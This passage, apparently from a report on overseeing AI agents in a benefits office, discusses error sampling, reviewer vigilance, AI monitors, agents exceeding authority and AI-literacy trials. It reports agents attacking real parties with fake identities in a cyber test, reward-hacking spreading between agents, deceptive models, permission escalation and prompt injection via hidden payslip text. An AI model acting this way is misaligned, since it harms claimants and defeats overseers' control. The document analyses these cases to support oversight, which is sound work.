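rounded up to a whole letter.

| Share of letters that are wrong | Checks needed if she recognises every error | Checks needed if she recognises half |
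|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

People tend to overestimate how much an error-free sample proves. If an official who catches every error checks 50 letters and finds none wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. (Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives roughly this upper limit.) In an office that sends 10,000 letters a month, up to 580 could be wrong, or twice as many if she catches only half the errors.

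Sampling also does little for the people whose letters are not in the sample, though it is a good way to learn how often an agent goes wrong. If 100 of the 10,000 letters are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain about 3 of them, and the other 97 or so will go out.

Whether to check every letter depends on what a mistake would cost. If a check costs $c$ and a wrong letter does harm worth $H$, checking them all is worthwhile when

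$$p\,r\,H>c$$

If 1% of letters are wrong, checkers recognise half the errors and each check costs £3 in staff time, then checking a letter is worthwhile only if an error in it would do more than £600 of harm. A false demand for two months' money could easily do that much, counting missed rent and hours on the phone, but a wrong date on an acknowledgement slip wouldn't. The formula leaves out the cost of wrongly blocking good letters, and including it would raise the threshold somewhat. An office might reasonably check every demand for repayment and every decision to stop a payment, and check a sample of the rest.

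The sample has to be random, because fifty letters from the top of Monday's pile may all be of one easy kind. Letters that the agent marks as doubtful are also worth checking, but they can't replace the random sample, since the agent may not mark a letter whose date it has misread. If the supplier replaces the model, the count has to start again, because the old sample describes an agent that the office no longer uses.

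### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

People tend to recognise a smaller share of errors when errors become rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have mostly studied it in visual search, where people look for things like weapons in X-rays of luggage or tumours in scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer, and changing nothing else, raised the share people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a weapon from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of weapons people missed.

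Most of these studies find that people can still tell targets from other things about as well as before, but want more evidence before they report one. They may also stop looking sooner. Professionals, including radiologists and airport screeners, show the effect too. But it doesn't appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign of it, even among novices, in a search that seems to have been fairly easy.

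Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those. Taking the majority view of seven students made this slightly worse, because a majority vote amplifies the more common answer, and slightly more than half of the answers on cancerous cells were wrong. An office could avoid this by letting either of two reviewers stop a letter. If each missed 51.1% of errors independently, both would miss only 26%. In practice the figure would be higher, because reviewers who have spent the week reading correct letters tend to miss the same mistakes.

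Researchers have tried many remedies, and most have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including filming people as they search and showing them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at. In their own experiments, adding extra targets worked. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, into the 250 real ones and pointed out each added T afterwards. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into images of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

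However, when students had to look for both Ts and Os, the improvement for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained that letter. By analogy, planting wrong dates in the caseworker's queue might help her notice wrong dates but not wrong rates of benefit. Remedies can also make people object too readily. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment in which 290 people on a medical image platform sorted images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. Giving people feedback on a set in which half the images showed cancerous cells reduced misses but increased false alarms.

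If the effect carries over from pictures to letters, which none of these studies tested, a better agent could make its overseer worse at catching errors. Suppose an agent gets 10% of 10,000 letters wrong and its overseer misses 20% of the errors. She stops 800 wrong letters, and 200 go out. The office then buys an agent that gets 1% wrong, and she starts missing 60% of the errors. She now stops 40 wrong letters, and 60 go out.

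Claimants are better off with the new agent, even though she has become less vigilant. But she now reads 250 letters for every error she stops, up from 12 or 13. If her managers still think she catches four errors in five, they will believe that only 20 wrong letters are getting through, and may therefore let the agent do riskier work.

### Checking work she could not do herself

Verifying an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Passi and colleagues give the example of a maze. If an AI's answer is only that there is a way through, the user has to solve the maze to check, but if it draws the route, she can just trace it. Similarly, a caseworker who could never have found an obscure regulation can look it up once the agent has cited it. If she can't follow the agent's formula for an award, she can test it on closed cases for which the office already knows the right amount.

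This works less well when the agent reports that there is nothing to find. It can't draw a line to prove that there is no way through the maze. Officials deal with many such claims, for example that no exception applies, that the applicant has no other income, or that nothing in the file contradicts the decision. The applicant with £17,200 in the bank qualified because of a letter about a late payment, and an agent that had overlooked the letter would have had nothing to show the official. To check that nothing is missing, she needs to know where to look, and experienced caseworkers know this better than newcomers. Even a list of records to open before any refusal can't cover every exception an experienced colleague would think of.

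### Using a second AI system

A second AI can read every letter and log, which no caseworker has time to do. It can also help people find mistakes. Passi and colleagues cite a study in which AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries.

The organisations that use AI to look for cheating don't rely on it completely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an AI monitor read the full sequence of each model's reasoning and actions. The institute tested the monitor on examples people had already identified, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its review tool found, and also warns that the tool may have missed others. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and AI judges potentially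 unreliable, and instead builds tasks in which software can detect a known cheat automatically.

An AI checker can fail at things people find easy. Marcoccia and colleagues needed to sort their participants' replies into attempts at an answer and admissions of ignorance. Two of the researchers did it by hand and rarely disagreed. They had planned to confirm the results with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but both models were too unreliable.

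A checker of only moderate quality could still be useful, partly because errors are more common among the letters it flags for a person to read. In the example of 10,000 letters with 100 wrong, the second AI might flag 80 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 495 (5%) of the right ones. The caseworker then has 575 letters to read, and 14% of them are wrong instead of 1%. She has far less to read and more reason to stay alert. The other 9,425 letters contain 20 errors, or about one in 470, and unless someone looks at some of them, nobody will find out what the checker misses.

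*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this choice for errors in American food benefits. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect and people reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 states or other jurisdictions reduced their error rates to the target. If people also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 did. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, adding ordinary reviews raised the number from 21 to 27, because the AI could not detect some types of error. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how well people and AI perform, but ordinary reviews would also help with any other checker that cannot detect some types of error.

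The second AI may well make the same mistakes as the first. If both are built on the same model, both may misread "3/5" as 5 March, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The office should at least give the checker the claimant's message and ask it to work out the date without seeing the first agent's answer. The office can measure the overlap by planting errors and counting how many get past both the checker and the caseworker.

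Rejecting bad work may not be enough when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments in which agents could see what their teammates had submitted. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. An office with many agents should therefore remove rejected work from the files that the other agents read, as well as stopping the letter from going out.

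## Recognising when an agent exceeds its authority: tests, incidents and usage records

An AI agent overreaches when it goes outside its instructions, its permissions or the legal power of the official it acts for. It can do this while getting every fact right, so to detect overreach the official has to know those limits and compare them with what the agent did.

### Three limits on an agent's authority

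Suppose a caseworker tells an agent to collect the missing documents for a housing claim. The claimant, who already receives help with his rent, has sent his new tenancy agreement but no payslips. The agent emails him to ask for them. When he has not replied after five days, it suspends his payments and emails to tell him they will resume once he sends the payslips.

The software allowed the suspension because the agent works through the caseworker's account, and she can suspend payments. But she had asked only for documents, and her instruction did not cover suspending payments to get them. Stopping somebody's rent money may well produce the documents faster, but it may also get him evicted. The law may forbid it too, for instance if the rules require an official to consider hardship first.

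| What the agent does | Does the software permit it? | Does the instruction cover it? | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the claimant to ask for payslips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tries to open his tax record | No, the system refuses | Arguably | Only if the office may see tax data for this purpose |
| Asks his landlord to confirm the rent | Yes | Arguably | Only if the office may reveal the claim to the landlord |
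| Suspends the payment on its own initiative | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
| Suspends the payment because the caseworker told it to | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

The case in the bottom row is the easiest to miss. A refused attempt normally appears in the action log as an error, and a step outside the instruction stands out when somebody compares the log with the instruction. But if the agent does exactly what the caseworker asked and the step is unlawful, it looks like any other step in the log, so she can only recognise it if she knows the rules.

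### Whether an official can hand a decision to a machine

British law illustrates how unclear the legal limit can be. Acts of Parliament usually give decisions to a minister. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision. The company lost. Under what is now called the Carltona principle, a decision by a suitably authorised official counts as the minister's own. Illingworth (2020), in *Medieval institutions*, quotes the court's practical reason that public business could not carry on if ministers had to take every decision in person.

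The caseworker's power to suspend a payment may rest on this principle. If so, an agent could acquire the power in two ways. A court might treat the agent as part of the department, as it treats the caseworker. Or the Act might allow the minister to delegate the decision, and a court might read that to include delegating it to a machine. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales (2025) warned against assuming either. His view matters because he is a justice of the UK Supreme Court, although a lecture is not a ruling. He points out that legislators have often not considered automation, even when writing modern Acts.

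The court's practical reason applies to agents at least as well as to officials, since departments have more cases than people to decide them. The minister also remains answerable to Parliament in both cases. But an official can weigh a claimant's circumstances and later explain how she judged them. Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to combat the code*, says automation raises questions including whether an administrative decision requires human cognition. Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, observes that the rule against delegation has become permissive and questions whether it still suits decisions by algorithm.

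The limits of authority are uncertain even for human officials. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a minister should have considered a detention order personally. Illingworth argues that the ruling has left the Carltona principle "dangerously uncertain".

Parliament can remove some of the doubt by legislating. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many benefit decisions for the minister if an officer is responsible for its operation. But computers in 1998 followed rules that programmers had written, and a court might hesitate to apply that provision to an agent that works out its own steps.

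Another difficulty arises when the rules say that an official *may* suspend a payment, because someone must then consider whether to do so in each case. Sales thinks it may be unlawful to use an automated system for such choices without oversight by the official who holds the power. Using one could be lawful if the official can show that her oversight was more than a token gesture, that she had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she considered all the relevant data. This would be hard to argue if a log showed her approving sixty suspensions in ten minutes.

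Caseworkers can't settle the Carltona question themselves, and training shouldn't expect them to. Instead, the department's lawyers could list the steps that only an official may take, and caseworkers could learn the list.

### Overreach in tests

The best-documented case of an agent exceeding its authority happened at a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 AISI was testing how well AI models could solve a cyber-security challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world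 harm.

Nine of the 10 runs in which an agent overstepped involved Claude Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 runs. These rates cannot be assumed to apply in a benefits office, because AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber-attacks. In a number of runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. In some runs, however, the agent had the instructions it needed and still overstepped.

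AISI then investigated why by recreating the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other developers' models.

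An official can't treat an agent's stated reason for a step as evidence that it was authorised to take it. If the agent writes that suspending a payment is standard procedure, she should look up the procedure. Asking the agent whether it is allowed to suspend payments isn't enough either, because it may correctly answer no and suspend the payment anyway.

Developers also test whether their models keep to the task. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, names two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor, one on authorised scope and the other on how it reported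 its actions. These faults are worse together, because an overseer who relies on the agent's report won't find out that it has overstepped.

A model that does well in its developer's tests may still overreach elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an earlier model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated cyber-security tests with the filters off. Both can be true because OpenAI looked at everyday coding work, while AISI chose a situation in which agents had already gone wrong. Neither setting is much like a housing claim, so an office would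 have to test the agent on obstacles from its own work, such as a claimant who doesn't reply.

### How overreach arises

A vague goal leaves the agent to decide where its task ends. An agent told to "sort out the missing documents" could take that to include a suspension. "Email the claimant, and tell me if he hasn't replied in five days" leaves no room for that reading. AISI had not told its agents to keep away from real people on the internet, because it had not previously been clear that they needed that instruction.

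An agent with wider permissions than its task needs can carry out a bad idea, such as wrongly suspending payments, that it could otherwise only suggest. Agents sometimes also grant more access than anyone requested. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three incidents inside the company, each stopped by an automated check. In one, somebody had asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

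In another of the three incidents, the agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. That would have made it available to everyone, not just the people meant to read it. The claimant's silence in the housing case is a similar obstacle, and the suspension is a way around it.

Government offices also have to read the documents the public sends them. A language model receives both the caseworker's instruction and the claimant's document as text, and it may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction. A fraudster could add a line to a payslip, in white text that a human reader wouldn't see, telling the agent to mark the claim as verified. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

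Defences against prompt injection have improved. At Anthropic's request, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios, 10 times each, on recent Claude models with the automated check switched on. None of the attempts succeeded, compared with 5.83% of those against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's product. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and acknowledges that OpenAI has since released an update that could change the result.

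Even after a perfect score, up to about 4% of attacks of the same kind could still succeed, if the 72 scenarios were a random sample. The reasoning is the same as for a sample of letters with no errors. Real fraudsters will also invent attacks that nobody has tested.

### Signs in a plan or an action log

None of the signs below proves that an agent has exceeded its authority, and an official who blocked every step that showed one of them would stop much legitimate work.

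| Sign | In the housing claim | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes something in a task that only involved asking or reading | The payment status goes from "active" to "suspended" | An official approved the change separately |
| It tries another route after a refusal | The tax system refuses access, so it searches a credit file | Staff normally use the credit file |
| It asks for wider access | It requests a supervisor's permissions | The office set its permissions too narrowly for the task |
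| It contacts somebody new | An email goes to the landlord | The claimant agreed to this |
| One step affects many people | It suspends every claim with missing payslips | The official asked for a batch |
| Its behaviour changes after it opens a document | It marks the claim as verified straight after reading an attachment | The attachment contained the payslips |
| It cites an authority without a source | It describes the suspension as "standard procedure" | The procedure exists and she can find it |

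The quickest way to use a long log is to start with the steps that sent or changed something, then work back from anything surprising. Here she would find the suspension, then five days of silence, and could infer that the agent was trying to get around the delay.

But she may find nothing suspicious in the plan. Before it started, the agent probably planned only to ask for the payslips, wait for them and update the file. The suspension became relevant only when the claimant didn't reply. An official who reviews a plan should therefore ask what the agent will do if a step fails, and tell it when to stop and come back to her.

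### How often people approve an agent's requests

The most detailed usage records come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has usually asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A perfect overseer would do the same if 97% of the requests were fine, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

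In a coding study, Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

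The testers' oversight quality also depends on how many harmless requests they refused. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users do, they scored about 0.11, close to what they would have scored by ignoring the content of the requests. Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmless commands the automated check blocked in the experiment, so some of the check's success could be due to general caution.

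Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. A caseworker would probably understand "suspend payment" more easily than many testers understood a line of code, though by her sixtieth request she may not be reading closely either.

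People change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it work without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

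This could reflect better oversight, since an experienced person may know when to pay attention. It could also reflect more ambitious tasks, which go wrong more often. The records count the interruptions but can't show how many were justified, or how many mistakes the person missed while looking at something else. People who keep using the agent for 750 sessions have probably also had better results with it than people who gave up.

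Many users respond to frequent approval requests by loosening the agent's permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem "approval fatigue". By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically anything.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of single requests. A plan is probably easier to judge because it sets out what the agent is trying to achieve, and users usually see it before they have clicked through many other requests. But a programmer may reject a plan just because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot overreach.

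An office could measure this by writing plans based on closed cases. Some plans would contain a step outside the instruction or one that only an official may take, and others would contain unusual but proper steps. Caseworkers would strike out any step the agent had no authority to take. A second group would review the same steps as single requests, to show whether the format makes a difference.

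### The arithmetic of long tasks

A small risk at each step adds up over a long task. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of exceeding its authority at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 200 steps is $1-0.995^{200}$, or about 63%.

| Steps in the task | 0.5% chance at each step | 0.05% chance at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.5% |
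| 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 92% | 22% |

An office that is happy with an agent after trying it on ten-step tasks knows little about how it will behave on 200-step tasks. For the risk of any overreach in a 200-step task to stay below 5%, the chance of overreach at each step would have to be no more than about 1 in 3,900.

The steps of a real task aren't independent. Most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test came from one sustained line of activity, and an agent that has got around one obstacle may well try to get around the next. If an agent overreaches on 0.5% of steps, a 200-step task contains one overreach on average. If overreaches always came in groups of ten, only 10% of tasks would contain any, but each of those tasks would contain ten. An official who finds one overreach in a log should therefore read the rest of the log before closing the case.

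### Narrow permissions or closer watching

Some people would rather restrict what an agent can do than rely on someone noticing when it goes too far. AISI found that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, when a technical barrier would have been more reliable. A rough calculation also supports restrictions. The table below shows the chance that at least one overreach takes effect in the 200-step task with a 0.5% risk at each step, using the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment.

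| Arrangement | Chance that an overreach takes effect |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 63% |
| A person reviews every step and stops 13.6% of overreaches | 58% |
| An automated check stops 89% of them | 10% |
| Nobody checks, but the agent can send or change something at only 4 of the 200 steps | 2% |

The numbers come from programming, and nobody should expect the same ones in a benefits office. But the gap between the second row and the last is so wide that their order would probably be the same even if the numbers were quite inaccurate. The agent in the last row could still read records it had no legitimate reason to read, a harm that row leaves out.

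But somebody has to choose those four steps. The OECD working group says that with agents, a person sets the goal and the boundaries and no longer directs each step. Setting boundaries also takes judgement, and Claude Code's users often set them far too wide. Boundaries that are too narrow cause trouble as well, because the agent keeps running into obstacles and somebody has to keep adjusting the settings.

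Software permissions are also a poor match for the law. The same permission might let an agent suspend payments to two neighbours, when suspending one is lawful and suspending the other is not, because the official has to take into account that the second has a sick child. An agent without that permission could still email a claimant that his money will stop on Friday, which might frighten him into borrowing.

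Narrow permissions seem to be the better protection against actions no caseworker would ever want the agent to take. They also leave the caseworker fewer requests to read, which may help her read the remaining ones properly. For the housing claim, the office could allow the agent only to read the claim file and send the claimant a standard request for documents. If the claimant did not reply within five days, the agent would return the case to the caseworker, who would decide whether to suspend the payment. The law may require her to make that decision anyway.

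## Trials of courses that explain AI

Even when an agent has narrow permissions, a caseworker still has to approve letters and decisions, and she might judge them better if she understood how the agent works. Most AI literacy courses are based on this idea. They explain how language models produce text, what they do well and badly, and how to write a prompt (the request a user types). Researchers have tested such teaching on consultants, doctors and students who were getting advice from AI, but none of the trials described here involved civil servants or agents.

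### Reliance, suspicion and discernment

Suppose that before a course, a caseworker blocks half of the agent's wrong letters and 10% of the right ones. The course could make her more reliant on the agent, more suspicious of it, or better at telling right letters from wrong ones. The table gives an invented example of each.

| | Wrong letters stopped | Right letters blocked | Oversight quality | $d'$ |
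|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| More reliance | 31% | 4% | 0.27 | 1.28 |
| More suspicion | 69% | 22% | 0.47 | 1.28 |
| Better discernment | 69% | 10% | 0.59 | 1.78 |

If she only becomes more trusting or more suspicious, her $d'$, which measures how well she distinguishes right from wrong, stays the same. But oversight quality, the simpler score, rises from 0.40 to 0.47 when she becomes more suspicious, so it can make suspicion look like a small gain in skill.

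A general course seems likelier to change how suspicious she is than how well she discriminates. The odds that a particular letter is wrong depend on how often the agent goes wrong and on what she can see in the case:

$$\text{odds for this letter}=\text{odds for the agent's letters in general}\times\text{strength of the evidence in this case}$$

A civil servant who learns only that AI makes mistakes becomes warier of all letters, good and bad alike. If she learns that agents misread ambiguous dates, she can tell which letters are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 5% of letters are wrong, and ambiguous dates are ten times as common in the cases behind wrong letters as in those behind right ones. The odds that a letter based on "3/5" is wrong are then $\frac{5}{95}\times 10$, or a chance of about 34%, so it would be sensible for her to open the claimant's message.

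### Consultants and the clothing company

The largest trial took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group, with 758 junior consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) describe how they and the firm designed a business case to mislead GPT-4, then the most capable model available. The task was to choose between a fictitious company's clothing brands. Randazzo and colleagues also used this case to study how GPT-4 responds to challenges. The spreadsheet of sales figures looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 picked the wrong brand when given all of this material and the instructions.

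The researchers gave this case to 373 consultants, who had just solved a similar one without AI. They randomly assigned some to work alone again, some to use GPT-4, and some to use GPT-4 after a training session that they called an overview. The consultants had reason to try, because good work counted towards their bonuses and the firm told the managers of the top 20% how well those consultants had done.

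*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes the overview, which lasted about half an hour. The consultants learned good practice in using GPT-4, saw it applied to a sample task, and then tried the model on the case they had just solved themselves. The session also covered pitfalls, with an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly and a warning against relying on it heavily for problems of this kind. A department could easily design a similar course for its own staff and think it balanced.

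| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and the overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

It is well established that using GPT-4 did harm on this case, but less certain that the overview added to it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared the two GPT-4 groups in three ways and got p-values from 0.082 to 0.095. If the overview had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eleven. A rough 95% margin of error for the overview's effect runs from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 22. Candelon and colleagues' statement that the trained consultants did "considerably worse" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Still, the overview is unlikely to have helped by more than 1 percentage point, which is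 a poor result for a session that warned people about this kind of problem.

The difference in speed is clearer. Consultants who had taken the overview finished almost five minutes sooner than the others who used GPT-4, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Graders who did not know which brand was right scored the recommendations for coherence. They rated the trained consultants' recommendations highest on average, although the gap between the two GPT-4 groups was clear only among consultants who had chosen the right brand. The more worrying result for a manager is that wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7, after adjusting for differences between the consultants, while right ones written without it scored about 6. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong ones.

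The other 385 consultants did 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe, work that suited GPT-4. The overview helped a little. Quality averaged 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview, and the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was statistically significant. When specialists in shoe design graded the work again, the group given the overview was still slightly ahead, but the difference was of borderline significance.

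So the overview raised quality on tasks GPT-4 did well and probably lowered it on tasks GPT-4 did badly, as one would expect if it made people rely on the model more. Candelon and colleagues found that on the shoe tasks, the further a consultant's final text departed from GPT-4's draft, the lower it tended to score. If the overview simply led people to keep more of the draft, it would have produced better shoe plans and worse advice for the clothing company.

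This is still an inference from two groups doing different work. The clothing case was meant to make GPT-4's first answer wrong for everyone, so a consultant who distrusted all of its answers would have done well. The trial can't show how many right answers such a person would have rejected.

### Students and the maths puzzles

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) did measure both kinds of mistake. The researchers recruited Estonian students in their last year of school and analysed the results of 36. Seventeen read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths, and the other 19 read the same introduction followed by a longer text about how the model works.

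The longer text explained that ChatGPT repeatedly predicts the next word, and how to write a clear and neutral prompt. It showed common mistakes in screenshots and warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong. It also advised students to ask more than once, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it, compared with 0.9 minutes on the introduction alone. The researchers left out five people who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, but an office training its whole staff could not leave such people out.

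The students then worked on eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a real answer from ChatGPT, and four of the answers were wrong. A student could use the answer or reject it and try the puzzle unaided.

| | Introduction only | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Oversight quality | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| $d'$ | 0.73 | 0.37 |

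Only the rise in right answers that students rejected was statistically significant. The last two rows, calculated from the group averages, suggest that the longer text made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With so few students, that drop could easily be due to chance, but the result provides no evidence that the text made them better.

The students who read the longer text seem to have become more suspicious of ChatGPT's answers in general. They rejected 44% of all the answers they saw, while the other students rejected 32%. Puppart and Aru doubt that the students had simply become averse to ChatGPT, because averse students should also have accepted fewer wrong answers. But these students did accept fewer wrong answers, by 7 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect.

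Students who rejected a wrong answer also usually failed to find the right one. Across both groups, they solved the puzzle in only 22 of 69 such cases, even though the researchers had removed ChatGPT's wrong answer from the options. The text had taught them about ChatGPT but not about maths. Similarly, a caseworker who sends back the repayment letter because AI is unreliable still has to work out what the claimant owes.

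The students who read the longer text felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they rejected almost twice as many right answers as the other students did.

### Doctors with twenty hours of training

Four minutes of reading is a weak test of AI literacy training. The 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) had all taken 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

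The doctors, who worked in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

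Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20. Only half the cases contained planted errors, so the drop in score on those cases was probably closer to 28 points.

Bad advice still misled these doctors after twenty hours of training. But the trial only accepted doctors who had taken the training, so it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, also enrolled only people who had trained.

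Another problem with attributing all 14 points to automation bias is that the comparison group had ordinary, mostly sound advice on the same three cases. A doctor who noticed every planted error would still have had to diagnose those patients without help, and might have scored lower than a colleague who had received the right answer. The 14 points therefore combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues avoided this problem by including a group with no AI.

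To measure the training's effect, researchers would need to give the flawed advice to some trained and some untrained doctors. If trained doctors then lost 14 points and untrained doctors lost 22, the training would have prevented 8 points of loss. The researchers would also have to check that trained doctors still made good use of sound advice.

### Trials in which a short text helped

Puppart and Aru summarise some earlier trials that had better results. Chiang and Yin (2021) gave people a short text cautioning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. The text significantly reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, as one would expect from better discernment.

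It is unclear why these texts worked and the Estonian one did not. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. The screenshots in their own trial showed ChatGPT's working, and they had chosen wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first. A simpler system that produces only a prediction gives people less information that might persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

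Chiang and Yin's text may also have worked because it told people when to be doubtful. Someone who knows that a system struggles with unfamiliar data can check whether a case is unusual and, if so, trust the advice less. The Estonian text listed mathematical and logical reasoning among ChatGPT's weaknesses, but all eight puzzles required such reasoning, so the warning could not help students decide on which puzzles to doubt ChatGPT. But people can also become less over-reliant by becoming more suspicious of all advice, so Chiang and Yin's result is weaker evidence than Morrill and Noetel's that people learned to tell good advice from bad.

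Teaching people about AI can also lead them to rely on it more for good reason. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a plan for an experiment on programmers, describes a 2023 trial by Pinski and colleagues in which people who had read about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more to it. The AI improved people's performance on average, so most of the extra delegation was probably sensible. But a trial in which the AI is usually right can't show whether people would notice when it was wrong.

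| Trial and teaching | What changed | Likeliest result |
|---|---|---|
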